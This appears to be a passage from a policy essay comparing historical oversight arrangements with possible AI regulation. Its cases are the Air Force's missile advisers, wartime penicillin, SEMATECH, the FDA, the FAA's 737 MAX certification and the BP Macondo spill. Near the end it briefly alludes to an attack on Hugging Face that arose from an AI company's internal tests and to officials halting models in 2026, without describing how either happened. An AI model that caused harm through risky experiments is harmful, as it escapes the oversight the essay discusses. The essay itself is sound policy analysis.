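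Even if STL was honest, it could not easily have answered the complaint. An engineer who rejected a rival's guidance system for good reasons had no way to prove that TRW's interests had played no part. Contractors who suspected that they had played a part had a reason to tell STL as little as possible, which would leave STL unable to direct whatever work they hid.

In a 1959 report, the House Committee on Government Operations acknowledged that the early missile programme had succeeded, but said that STL "must be converted into a nonprofit institution" if it was to have any future with the Air Force. The company's severest critics saw it as "another private contractor pursuing its stockholders' interests first and the government's interest second", in words quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

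The Air Force's own inquiry, under Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology, reported in January 1960. Millikan's committee thought STL had done excellent work but had grown far beyond the original plan, partly by taking on tasks that industry could do. By then several manufacturers seemed able to manage a missile programme themselves. The Air Force had also improved, but still could not direct one without expert outside help. The committee therefore wanted a permanent civilian adviser to plan ahead, sketch initial designs, evaluate contractors' proposals and monitor their progress. The adviser was not to compete with anyone on finished hardware, experimental systems or new technical ideas.

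Three of the committee's nine members came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, Bendix Aviation and Hughes Aircraft, all of which could hope for more work if STL gave some up. The committee's advice to hand projects to industry therefore deserves some suspicion. Its view that the Air Force still needed help is more believable, since those companies might have preferred a customer that knew less.

STL was determined to keep making a profit, so the Air Force sponsored a new nonprofit company, the Aerospace Corporation, in June 1960. By the end of that year, Aerospace had bought STL's newly finished research centre in El Segundo, near Los Angeles, and hired more than 1,700 people, about a third of them scientists and engineers, according to the careers site Zippia. Some of the engineers came from STL. The Aerospace Corporation's *The History Of Aerospace* lists the conversion of Atlas, Titan and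 Minuteman missiles into space boosters among the company's first projects. STL had supervised all three missiles, so the engineers who moved from STL could keep working on missiles they already knew.

Millikan's committee had also advised against moving everything at once. It thought manufacturers could soon take full responsibility for Thor and Atlas, but probably not for Titan or Minuteman for some time. The Air Force could therefore build up Aerospace without first breaking up the teams on its most urgent projects.

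In 1961 the Secretary of the Air Force, Eugene Zuckert, published rules for Aerospace and four similar nonprofits. They had to open their business affairs to the Air Force almost as if they were part of it, and consult it before working for anyone else. Because these nonprofits saw other contractors' technical secrets, contracting officers were to consider having the government own the nonprofits' inventions. Zuckert thought salaries were perhaps the hardest problem. He let the nonprofits pay more than the civil service where industry did, but told them they were not free to always outbid the market. A similar nonprofit for AI could probably match an engineer's industry salary under such a rule, but not the shares in a fast-growing company that often come with it.

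Some members of Congress and congressional auditors had suggested that the government build this expertise among its own staff. The Air Force rejected the idea, and the nonprofit became permanent. The Aerospace Corporation (2024) reported that it had more than 4,600 employees and still ran a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), the type of body Liu would use to assess AI models.

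In 1954 nobody had the decisive knowledge needed to build an intercontinental missile, so the US government did not have to extract it from anyone. It paid a company to gather the right people, who learned by doing the work, much as the staff of Los Alamos had. Buying gave the government strong leverage because the missiles had no other American customer. By 1960 the government could check its contractors, but it relied mostly on the Aerospace Corporation, a private nonprofit that was independent of the manufacturers. The Air Force funded the corporation, which never had much independence from it.

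The manufacturers also came to need the work. *Ghost Metropolis*, a history of Los Angeles, says that missiles, satellites and their electronics made up less than 1 percent of Lockheed's sales through 1953 and more than half of its $1.3 billion in sales in 1960. Withholding designs from the Air Force's adviser would be very expensive for such a company.

A government setting up a body to assess AI could copy Aerospace's ban on competing and its rules on pay, but not the steady supply of designs and test data that kept Aerospace's engineers up to date. Manufacturers supplied those because they were building missiles for the Air Force, whereas AI companies build most of their models for other customers.

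### Penicillin

In July 1941 the Oxford scientists Howard Florey and Norman Heatley came to the United States with penicillin, a drug they could not make in quantity. Their team had shown that it could kill infectious bacteria, but had collected only enough to treat six patients. British factories were busy with other wartime drugs. American contacts sent the two men to the Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, because of its expertise in fermentation, the use of living cultures to make chemicals. The Agricultural Research Service, the laboratory's parent agency, records that they arrived on 14 July and that work began the next day.

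The Peoria staff could start so quickly because they were already looking for ways to make moulds grow faster. This is an example of what Cohen and Levinthal called absorptive capacity. Florey and Heatley knew far more about penicillin, but the Peoria scientists knew enough about mould to improve on the pair's methods almost at once.

The Peoria laboratory fed the mould corn-steep liquor, a by-product of milling corn, which raised the yield roughly tenfold. It also led the search for strains that produced more penicillin. Its third contribution was submerged fermentation, in which the mould grows throughout the liquid. At Oxford the mould had grown as a mat on top of a shallow liquid, so doubling output meant doubling the surface, and a factory would have needed thousands of bottles. With submerged fermentation, output depends on volume, so one large tank can replace many bottles.

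Running that tank is a separate skill. The mould needs air throughout the tank, so the operators have to pump in large amounts, all of it sterile because stray bacteria can destroy the penicillin. They also have to keep the liquid at the right temperature. A mistake that would spoil one flask in a laboratory can spoil thousands of litres in a factory.

Pfizer, then a chemical company in Brooklyn, was unusually well prepared for this. It had made citric acid by fermentation since the 1920s, and it developed the deep-tank process that the American Chemical Society later honoured as the means of mass-producing penicillin (Occupational Health & Safety, *ACS Honors Pfizer for WWII Penicillin Innovation*, 2008). Other companies also learned the process. According to MIT Technology Review, producers replaced their flasks and milk bottles within a few years with tanks of thousands of litres, like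 those at Merck's plant in New Jersey.

Historians and participants have argued ever since about who deserves the credit. Mailer and Mason's *Penicillin* mentions broad differences of opinion among the scientists, governments and laboratories involved. The American Chemical Society, which honoured Pfizer, also calls Peoria a key contributor in its *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. The two judgments are compatible, because Peoria's scientists found out which mould to grow and what to feed it, and showed that it could grow in a tank, while the companies' engineers made very large tanks work every day.

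Some of the private skill that the government needed in 1941 had originally come from a government laboratory. James Currie, a government chemist, published research in 1917 on making citric acid with a mould. He then joined Pfizer, which built its citric acid business on his work. People who now leave public AI bodies for companies take knowledge with them in a similar way.

Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle were the first four companies to help, according to the National WWII Museum (2017). Vannevar Bush's wartime agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, coordinated them. At first each company did its own research and reported the results to a government medical committee, which could share them only with the company's permission. Merck and Squibb agreed to share results with each other in February 1942, and Pfizer joined them in September. Heatley had meanwhile brought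 some of Oxford's skill to Merck, where he worked for several months.

Competitors who pool their production methods would normally risk prosecution under antitrust law, which forbids them to combine against their customers. In 1942 Congress let the chairman of the War Production Board exempt cooperation that the war required. The board controlled scarce industrial materials, and in 1943 it took charge of expanding penicillin production. It considered more than 175 companies and chose 21, which then got priority for steel and equipment. *Alexander Fleming*, a medical history article, credits an "unprecedented free exchange of technical information" with speeding up production. The early rule about permission suggests that the exchange was less free at first.

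American penicillin output rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to 1.663 trillion in 1944 and more than 6.8 trillion in 1945, over 300 times as much in two years. (A unit measures the drug's strength, and a single dose contains many thousands.) Most of this growth came after companies had opened large tank plants. Historydraft, a timeline website, says the United States had 2.3 million doses ready for the invasion of Normandy in 1944. It gives the government laboratory in Peoria too much credit by attributing this to the research on corn-steep liquor there.

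Researchers outside the American programme also acquired the skill. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) describes researchers in the Netherlands who made penicillin during the war with their own production methods and put it on the market in 1946. They worked at a yeast company in Delft, so they already understood fermentation. A team with a closely related skill could evidently work out the rest within a few years, even under German occupation. An AI laboratory that already trained modest models would have a similar advantage over one that started from nothing.

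Knowledge of penicillin was at first divided among researchers at Oxford, who understood the drug, researchers in Peoria, who understood the mould, and a few companies that knew how to grow it in tanks. The government could influence production because it bought the drug, allocated the steel and could suspend antitrust law. By the end of the war it could judge a strain or a growing medium, but it had never learned to run a penicillin factory and did not need to. The government controlled who got the drug during the war, but Merck and Pfizer had other products and expected to sell penicillin to civilians afterwards, so they did not depend on the government as Lockheed came to.

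In both the penicillin exchange and the one between Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency over the classifier, each side had something the other lacked. But the drug companies shared their methods when hardly anyone had a profitable process to protect, while AI companies already earn a great deal from the methods that a public laboratory would want to see. The drug companies also feared that chemists would soon synthesise penicillin and make every fermentation tank worthless, so secrets about tanks were worth less. Peoria gave the companies better strains and growing methods that they needed, but a public AI laboratory would have little to teach AI companies about training.

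### SEMATECH

By 1987 American chip makers had profitable secrets and a common rival in Japan, which had overtaken the United States in chip production two years earlier. The Defense Department worried about relying on foreign chips in its weapons. Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH (from "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Together the companies contributed about $100 million a year, and the Defense Department contributed about the same amount.

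Each SEMATECH member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that about 220 of the 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, for six to 30 months. Executives said that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily when people worked together, which fits what weapons designers said about tacit knowledge.

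SEMATECH's original plan was for its members to develop better chipmaking methods together. It meant to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, on building and using its own factory to demonstrate advanced methods. Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps of coating, baking and etching. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998) explain in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* that manufacturers often master these steps by experiment rather than theory, and find them hard to repeat on other machines or at other sites. A company that gets more working chips from each silicon wafer than its competitors can charge less or make more profit, so none of the members wanted to teach the others how it did this.

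In its second year, SEMATECH shifted its focus to the companies that made chip-making equipment. Chip makers bought from many of the same suppliers, so they could jointly pay for a better etching machine without revealing how they would use it. Ham and colleagues call the members' reluctance to share their methods the main reason for the change. *Federal Research* (1992), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, gives another reason, which is that an internal study had found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, threatening the suppliers' survival. Many suppliers were too small and short of cash to compete consistently, according to *A Report to Congress* by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH. Both explanations are probably right, since helping the suppliers gave members a useful joint project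 that didn't require sharing their secrets.

SEMATECH spent less than $30 million on projects with equipment makers in 1989 and about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991. By 1992 it was using only about 60 percent of its factory's capacity. The suppliers also had secrets and worried that these would leak to their competitors, so SEMATECH moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' premises and generally let them own the resulting inventions.

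Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had strayed from its original purpose and was handing out money to equipment companies. Smaller chip makers complained that the $1 million minimum charge was heavy for a company with sales of under $100 million, and many said they could not spare their best engineers for a year in Texas.

Some of the secrecy turned out to be unnecessary. Members told GAO that once they started talking to each other, they often found they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. AI companies may also be guarding some training methods that their rivals already know, but a company can't check this without risking revealing methods that are still secret.

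### Did SEMATECH make companies do more research?

Irwin and Klenow asked whether the SEMATECH consortium raised or lowered its members' research spending. Companies tend to neglect research that would help their rivals as much as themselves. If SEMATECH committed its members to paying for such research, their total spending should have risen, by at most the 1 percent of sales they paid in dues. If it mainly saved them from repeating one another's experiments, their total spending should have fallen.

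They compared members with other American chip companies, using a sample of 71 companies from 1970 to 1993 and controlling for each company's usual spending, its age and conditions in each year. Membership was associated with a fall in research spending of about 1.4 percent of sales. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so the fall amounted to about $300 million a year.

In their model, a large joint saving can come from research that is not very useful to any single company. Let θ be the amount of its own research, in dollars, that each member can drop for every dollar SEMATECH spends. If 14 identical members each pay 1 percent of sales and the government doubles the money, each member can cut its own research by 2 × 14 × θ, or 28θ, percent of sales, for a net saving of 28θ − 1 percent after dues. If the net saving is 1.4 percent, θ is about 0.09. The members paid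 50 cents of each dollar of joint research, and that dollar replaced only about 9 cents of each member's own research but about $1.20 across all 14.

When Kenneth Flamm and Qifei Wang of the University of Texas reran the numbers for *SEMATECH Revisited*, they found that the original article had swapped two sets of results and printed at least one estimate far too large. The article's sample included only six of the 14 members, and a dozen of its 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing chips. When they added more companies and years, Flamm and Wang still found signs that members had cut research somewhat, but the margins of error were very wide. The $300 million figure is therefore a rough guess, and the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

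They also disagreed about what a fall in spending would mean. Irwin and Klenow argued that savings from shared research give the government no reason to pay for it, because companies should be willing to pool such research for their own benefit. Flamm and Wang answered that the public can gain more from an invention than the inventor earns, even if no rival copies it. They added that shared work can lead to more private research. For example, two companies might each need the same three preliminary projects done before they can develop different products. Neither may think it worth paying for all three alone, but both may go ahead if they split the cost.

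The members' later behaviour is better evidence that SEMATECH was useful to them. After federal funding ended in 1996, the companies kept paying, and they paid more than before. Intel had earlier estimated its savings at $200–300 million, for annual payments of about $17 million. The subsidy may still have been unnecessary, since companies that valued the work so highly might have paid for it from the start. SEMATECH's part in the American industry's recovery is also uncertain, because the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had shifted from memory chips towards processors.

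### What the government learned from the chip makers

The Defense Department had DARPA, its advanced research agency, oversee SEMATECH. Congress wanted industry to lead, so it limited the department's power to change the research programme. DARPA's staff could still attend board meetings and ask difficult questions, and GAO judged that they had the technical expertise to do so. In May 1988, before providing money, DARPA made SEMATECH promise to produce a detailed operating plan and to put at least 20 percent of its spending into outside research. A year later the members themselves decided they needed to spend far more than that on suppliers. DARPA's experts could evidently recognise a weak plan without knowing how any member made its chips.

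The companies held the decisive knowledge when SEMATECH began, and they still held it when federal funding ended. The government's only leverage was its funding of $100 million a year. That was about half a percent of the 1991 sales of the members in Irwin and Klenow's sample, so threatening to withdraw it could not have made any company share what it knew. The government gained some independent expertise through DARPA, enough to supervise a research programme but not to check a company's claims about its own factory.

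In both knowledge and income, AI companies are much more like the chip makers than like Lockheed in 1960. If a government paid half the cost of a consortium for them, they would probably keep their training methods to themselves and work on things they all need, such as better tests, tools for monitoring AI agents and protection for model weights. A public laboratory could usefully join, because its staff would learn about the shared tools and perhaps, like DARPA's, become good at questioning plans.

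They would be much less likely to see a company's records of failed safety tests. SEMATECH's members shared information when the results would improve their own factories. An AI company might benefit similarly from comparing incidents with its rivals, because an attack that worked on one model may work on another. But it would also give officials evidence they could use to restrict its products, a risk chip makers did not face when they discussed a faulty etching machine.

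## Regulators that depend on the companies they oversee

A drug company can't sell a new medicine without the government's permission, so it has a much stronger reason to show officials its test results than SEMATECH's members had to show officials a factory. Aircraft makers and oil companies that drill in federal waters need permission too. In each of these industries, private companies own the technology and know it best, and officials who could not build it themselves have to decide whether it is safe.

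### How a veto over medicines produces evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes no drugs, but it can stop companies from selling them. Congress gave it this power after a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent in 1937 and killed more than 100 people. From 1938, companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and they could sell it if officials did not object in time.

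Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer, used this power in 1960 against thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She told the company that its evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. She did not need to know that the drug caused severe birth defects, which doctors abroad recognised late the following year, because the company had to convince her that it was safe. In 1962 Congress strengthened the rule by requiring companies to prove that a drug worked as well, and to wait for explicit approval.

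Before a company first gives a new drug to a person, FDA officials have 30 days to stop the trial. Trials typically begin with a few dozen volunteers and end with hundreds or thousands of patients, some of whom get a placebo or an existing treatment. When the company applies for approval, it has to include the studies that went badly and supply records for individual patients as well as averages. FDA statisticians rerun the analysis from these records. Inspectors visit the factories and some of the clinics that ran the trials.

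The veto gives the regulator access to companies' existing files and also leads companies to produce new evidence. Few companies would otherwise spend years on a large controlled trial that might show their product to be useless, so much of the evidence would not exist without the veto.

The FDA's files are also more complete than the medical journals. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues searched the published literature for 74 antidepressant trials from the agency's files. The FDA had judged 38 positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Journals never published 22 of the other 36, and they published 11 in a form that made them look successful. As a result, 94 percent of the trials in the journals appeared successful, while the FDA had judged only 51 percent of all the trials positive.

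Companies hand over this material partly because the FDA keeps much of it confidential. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets, such as a manufacturing process. A reviewer who has read about liver damage in one company's unpublished trial can't tell a competitor with a similar drug, but can ask the competitor to test its patients' livers. The agency can learn from every company's failures, which no single company can do. A competitor can also benefit from secret data without seeing it. Once the original drug's patents and other legal protection have run out, the maker of a generic copy only has to show that the copy is equivalent, and the FDA relies on what it already decided about the original.

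This secrecy harms everyone else. In a 2015 study, FDA staff compared 61 of the agency's rejection letters with the companies' announcements and found that the announcements included only about 14 percent of the agency's statements. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the seven companies mentioned this in a press release. The FDA began publishing many of its rejection letters in 2025.

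### Who pays the reviewers

Until 1992, taxpayers paid for drug reviews, which often took more than two years. Congress then let the FDA charge companies, on the condition that it work to deadlines. A company now pays over $4 million to submit an application with clinical trial data, and the agency aims to decide most ordinary applications within ten months of accepting them for review. Company fees cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of regulating human drugs.

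The fee is the same whether the FDA approves the drug or rejects it, so paying it does not buy a favourable decision. Critics worry about indirect influence, because the fee law expires every five years and the agency negotiates its deadlines and procedures with the industry before each renewal. The agency would lose much of its staff if the law lapsed, so it has a reason to keep companies satisfied.

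Deadlines may also affect regulators' decisions. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely than others to later have serious safety problems. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors, and the size of the effect remains in dispute.

In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the key trial was adequate evidence the drug worked. One of the agency's statisticians had also objected. A congressional inquiry later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen. The agency had the expertise to see what was wrong with the evidence, but its managers overruled the people who objected.

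Drug regulation is still impressive by the four tests used for the earlier precedents. Companies start with nearly all the knowledge about a drug, and the FDA gets access to it through licensing. Its reviewers can judge the results for themselves, though they could not make the drug. Companies don't depend on government orders, but they earn nothing in the United States from a drug the FDA rejects. The FDA depends on the companies for both money and information. The dependence on money is easier to fix, because Congress could fund the reviewers itself.

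### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also has a veto, since airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified its design. But it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer. Under a system called organization designation authorization, the manufacturer selects and pays experienced employees who check, on the FAA's behalf, that designs and test results comply with the rules. The agency makes some decisions itself and supervises the rest. At the time of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

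In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing without these employees would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year. The manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft better than anyone the government could hire. Flying had also long been very safe under this system. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General described the FAA's safety record as historically excellent even while criticising the agency over the 737 MAX.

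The arrangement had become looser over time. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at each company, who dealt directly with the agency's own specialists. Under the newer system the engineers reported to Boeing managers, so an engineer with doubts about a design had to raise them first with people who wanted to finish the aircraft.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing wanted the plane to feel the same to pilots, so that airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. The company added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. Two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a single sensor failed and wrongly triggered MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down (Fortune,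 2020).

Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modest change to an existing system, one that would act only in rare manoeuvres. In 2016 its engineers extended the software to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. Boeing sent the agency no certification documents describing the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers later told the inspector general that they did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. Those officials had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports the inspector general's conclusion that limitations in the FAA's guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of the software.

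In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and thought the result could be catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the company also never told the FAA or its customers about the slower response, because the rules didn't require it to.

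A House committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the causes it listed include production pressure, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation", meaning that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had failed to do so. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the final report, but the inspector general, who worked separately, also criticized the FAA.

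Missing information only partly explains how the FAA handled the 737 MAX. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had already sent pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, and it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the analysis.

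The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and its own engineers and pilots examined the redesigned software in detail before the agency let the plane fly again. The FAA could have demanded an equally thorough review before it certified the 737 MAX in 2017, but the officials who would have had to insist on one didn't know it was needed. The information was hidden from them even though some of the people who had it were formally acting for the government.

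### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress reformed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without the pilot, and face penalties for knowingly withholding this information. The FAA approves each company employee who acts on its behalf, assigns each of them an adviser at the agency, and can fine managers who interfere with their work. Before it delegates a decision about a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

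The law could not supply experienced engineers. Two months after it passed, Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the inspector general believed the FAA still had too few engineering resources and still did not thoroughly oversee the Boeing employees who approve designs. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts. The new disclosure rules did not cover that kind of mistake, and the head of the FAA admitted that the agency had supervised Boeing's factories too lightly.

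The FAA had about as much power over aircraft manufacturers as the FDA had over drug companies, because airlines would not pay for an aircraft that the FAA had not licensed. But it had less independent expertise than the FDA, because most of the people able to examine MCAS properly worked for Boeing.

### Five thousand barrels a day

On 20 April 2010, BP lost control of its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil poured out 5,000 feet below the surface for most of the next three months. The government had no equipment that could stop the leak, and for weeks officials did not know how much oil was escaping.

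| Date in 2010 | Barrels of oil a day | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Coast Guard and BP |
| 28 April | 5,000 | Coast Guard, from a government scientist's note |
| 1 May | 26,500 | Ian MacDonald, Florida State University |
| 13 May | 10,000–50,000 | Three university scientists, from BP's video |
| 19 May | About 50,000 | Steven Wereley, Purdue University, after a second video |
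| 27 May | 12,000–25,000, as a lower bound | Official Flow Rate Technical Group |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 | The same group |
| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | The same group, with the energy secretary's team |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, later 53,000 | The same two teams |

Most of these figures come from *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a staff draft from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. The draft traces the estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, which remained official for a month, to an unsolicited one-page note from a government scientist. He wanted to warn his superiors that the leak was several times larger than 1,000 barrels a day.

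He assumed that a mixture of oil and gas, half of it oil, was leaving a pipe 40 centimetres wide at 15 centimetres a second. That is about 1,630 cubic metres of the mixture a day, which contains about 5,100 barrels of oil. He called the result very rough, noted that the speed could be twice as high, and did not count a second leak. At the end of May, a team from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution measured the flow with sonar and acoustic sensors. Their result implies a speed of about 1.4 metres a second for a pipe of that width, nine times his figure.

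Outsiders made much better estimates as soon as they had some data. BP released 30 seconds of video on 12 May, and within a day three university scientists (an engineer, a marine geophysicist and an astrophysicist) had produced figures far above the official one. The engineer, Wereley, used a program that tracks the billows in a plume from frame to frame to calculate their speed. The scientists' ranges were wide, but the official estimate did not reach a similar level for another month.

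BP had a reason to prefer a low estimate, because the law set civil fines by the barrel. In early May it had asked the Woods Hole team to measure the flow, then cancelled to concentrate on lowering a containment dome over the leak. BP later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress. According to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, the company admitted that a senior executive had withheld documents and manipulated estimates to understate the flow, while its own engineers were calculating much higher rates. No court convicted the executive. In this case, a short video was better evidence of the flow than the company's statements.

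### The scientists on the eighteenth floor

*Stopping the Spill*, another staff draft from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, draws on interviews with many of the people involved. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had at most five people in Houston, where BP was running the response to the spill. They checked BP's procedures for safety hazards but did not assess whether a plan was likely to work. One of them thought the industry had ten times the agency's expertise. When senior officials asked what the staff would do if the government took over, two said they would hire a major oil company.

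In early May, scientists and engineers arrived from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three weapons laboratories. Marcia McNutt, the director of the US Geological Survey, stayed in Houston to oversee the work for the interior secretary. Steven Chu, the energy secretary and a Nobel laureate in physics, brought in a team of prominent advisers. One was Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb and later helped put out oil fires in Kuwait. Some of the other advisers had no experience with oil and gas.

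The laboratory staff could not contribute much to the decisions at first. They worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters while the regulators worked on the third, and one regulator who stayed until early July never dealt with the laboratory staff. BP answered specific questions but volunteered little, so the staff had to learn enough about deep wells to know what to ask. In the meantime they helped BP diagnose its equipment, for example by taking gamma-ray images of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves that should have sealed the well.

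In late May BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down. BP's vice president of engineering later told the commission's staff that the method was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were flowing. Engineers from the laboratories had modelled it using the official estimate of 5,000 barrels a day. The true flow was around 60,000, and three attempts in three days failed.

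On the night after the last attempt, BP's staff met privately to work out why it had failed. Lars Herbst, a regional director of the Minerals Management Service, and Kevin Cook, a Coast Guard admiral, walked in and said they had a right to be there. This surprised BP's staff, since officials had apparently never insisted before. BP favored the explanation that the mud had escaped through broken disks in the side of the well. The laboratories did their own calculation and found that only a fraction of the mud could have escaped that way.

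Officials became much more demanding after that. By mid-June the scientists had a formal procedure for requesting data, and from 19 June BP had to submit every planned step for review. The scientists made BP prepare for the worst case each time. Their questions irritated some of BP's engineers, who thought theoretical scientists misunderstood practical risk and were slowing the work down.

Some of the questions did waste time. The advisers wanted a pressure gauge in a loose cap BP had placed over the leak. The commission's staff wrote in one draft that the gauge was probably broken, but in the other they credited pressure readings from that cap with the first accurate official estimate of the flow. Both accounts could be right if the gauge worked for its first day or two.

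### The night of 15 July

By July BP had built a cap that could close the well completely. But closing it might force oil sideways through a damaged part of the well, up through the rock and out of the seabed, where it would be almost impossible to contain. A team from the Geological Survey and the three laboratories calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before oil reached the seabed. Officials set a safety limit of 20,000 barrels.

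*Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo Well* (Hickman, Hsieh et al., 2012) describes a test that the government and BP agreed on beforehand, which was to close the cap and measure the pressure beneath it. If the pressure levelled off below 6,000 pounds per square inch, the well was probably leaking badly and BP would have to reopen it within six hours. A pressure above 7,500 meant the well was probably sound and could stay closed for at least 48 hours. Anything in between could mean either a slow leak or a reservoir that had lost more oil than expected. In that case, BP could keep the well closed for 24 hours while the scientists tried to find out which.

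BP closed the cap on the afternoon of 15 July, and the pressure rose to about 6,600 psi. One member of the team thought this indicated a leak of some 3,500 barrels a day. Within an hour and a half, Chu's advisers agreed that BP should reopen the well. Herbst, who had not been at their meeting, looked at the data and agreed with BP that the well should stay closed overnight. Admiral Cook settled the matter by pointing out that they had planned for this result and had agreed to allow 24 hours. At 3,500 barrels a day, the leak would have taken nearly six days to reach even the cautious limit of 20,000 barrels, so keeping the well closed overnight was a fairly small risk if the estimate was right.

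Steve Hickman of the Geological Survey photographed the pressure curve with his phone and sent it to his colleague Paul Hsieh, a hydrologist in California. Overnight, Hsieh adapted MODFLOW, a program for simulating groundwater, to the oil reservoir. He assumed that the well had released 55,000 barrels a day for 86 days and was not leaking into the rock. The model gave a pressure very close to the measured one, which meant that a sound well and a depleted reservoir could explain the reading.

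BP's engineers had independently reached the same conclusion. The officials and scientists at the next morning's meeting have different memories of whose presentation mattered more. Cook said Hsieh's model gave the government team the confidence to keep the well closed, according to the Service to America Medals, an awards programme for federal employees. BP badly wanted the well to stay closed, so its own analysis could hardly have reassured officials as much as Hsieh's. His model could not rule out a leak, and ships spent the following weeks searching for one with sonar and seismic surveys but found none.

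The scientists who came to Houston took about a month to become effective at overseeing BP, and about six weeks to get a formal right to review its plans. Individuals who had data were much faster. Wereley needed a day and Hsieh a night, because each already had a method he could apply to a new problem. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's point that related research helps people absorb outside knowledge.

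But Hsieh's model relied on BP's proprietary figures for the rock and the oil. If BP had withheld those figures, he could not have built the model in a night, and if BP had falsified them, he might have got the wrong answer. Most of Chu's team were also too pessimistic on the evening of 15 July, when the outmatched regulator was right. The outsiders had learned only to judge the work, so BP still had to design and install the cap, with its own money and its contractors' ships.

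The industry therefore held the decisive knowledge throughout. Although BP did not rely on sales to the government, it needed federal permission to drill in American waters. Officials let it make the first emergency attempts to close the well without approval, but they had to approve its later plans. This gave them the power to demand information. For the first month they used that power mostly to approve procedures.

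### What AI regulation is missing

American AI companies don't need approval to release a model, and officials test models before release only if the companies agree. Drug companies have to wait until their evidence is good enough, so Frances Kelsey of the FDA could hold up thalidomide merely by remaining unconvinced. Officials who want to stop an AI model after its launch have to find a law that lets them, as they did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

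Congress could create an approval requirement with one law, but officials would also need to know what to ask for. Drug reviewers can compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. Aviation rules require failures that would destroy an aircraft to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than one per billion flight hours. AI has no settled equivalent. A model's abilities can depend on how much compute and which tools people give it, and developers may change both after a test. Without an agreed standard, an approval requirement would give officials wide discretion, and companies would have good reason to fear favouritism.

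Reviews would also have to be much faster than those for drugs, because a ten-month review would last at least as long as most estimates of a frontier model's lead over open-weight models. A faster review is possible, but it would rely more on evidence the company had already collected, and officials would have less time to find what was missing.

Review at release also comes too late for risks that arise in internal tests, such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The FDA's rule for a drug's first human trial is a closer model for such tests than its rule for final approval. Under a similar rule, a company would have to describe a risky experiment and its safeguards in advance, and officials would have a fixed time to object. This would help only if officials could tell a dangerous experiment from a routine one, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do in June 2026.

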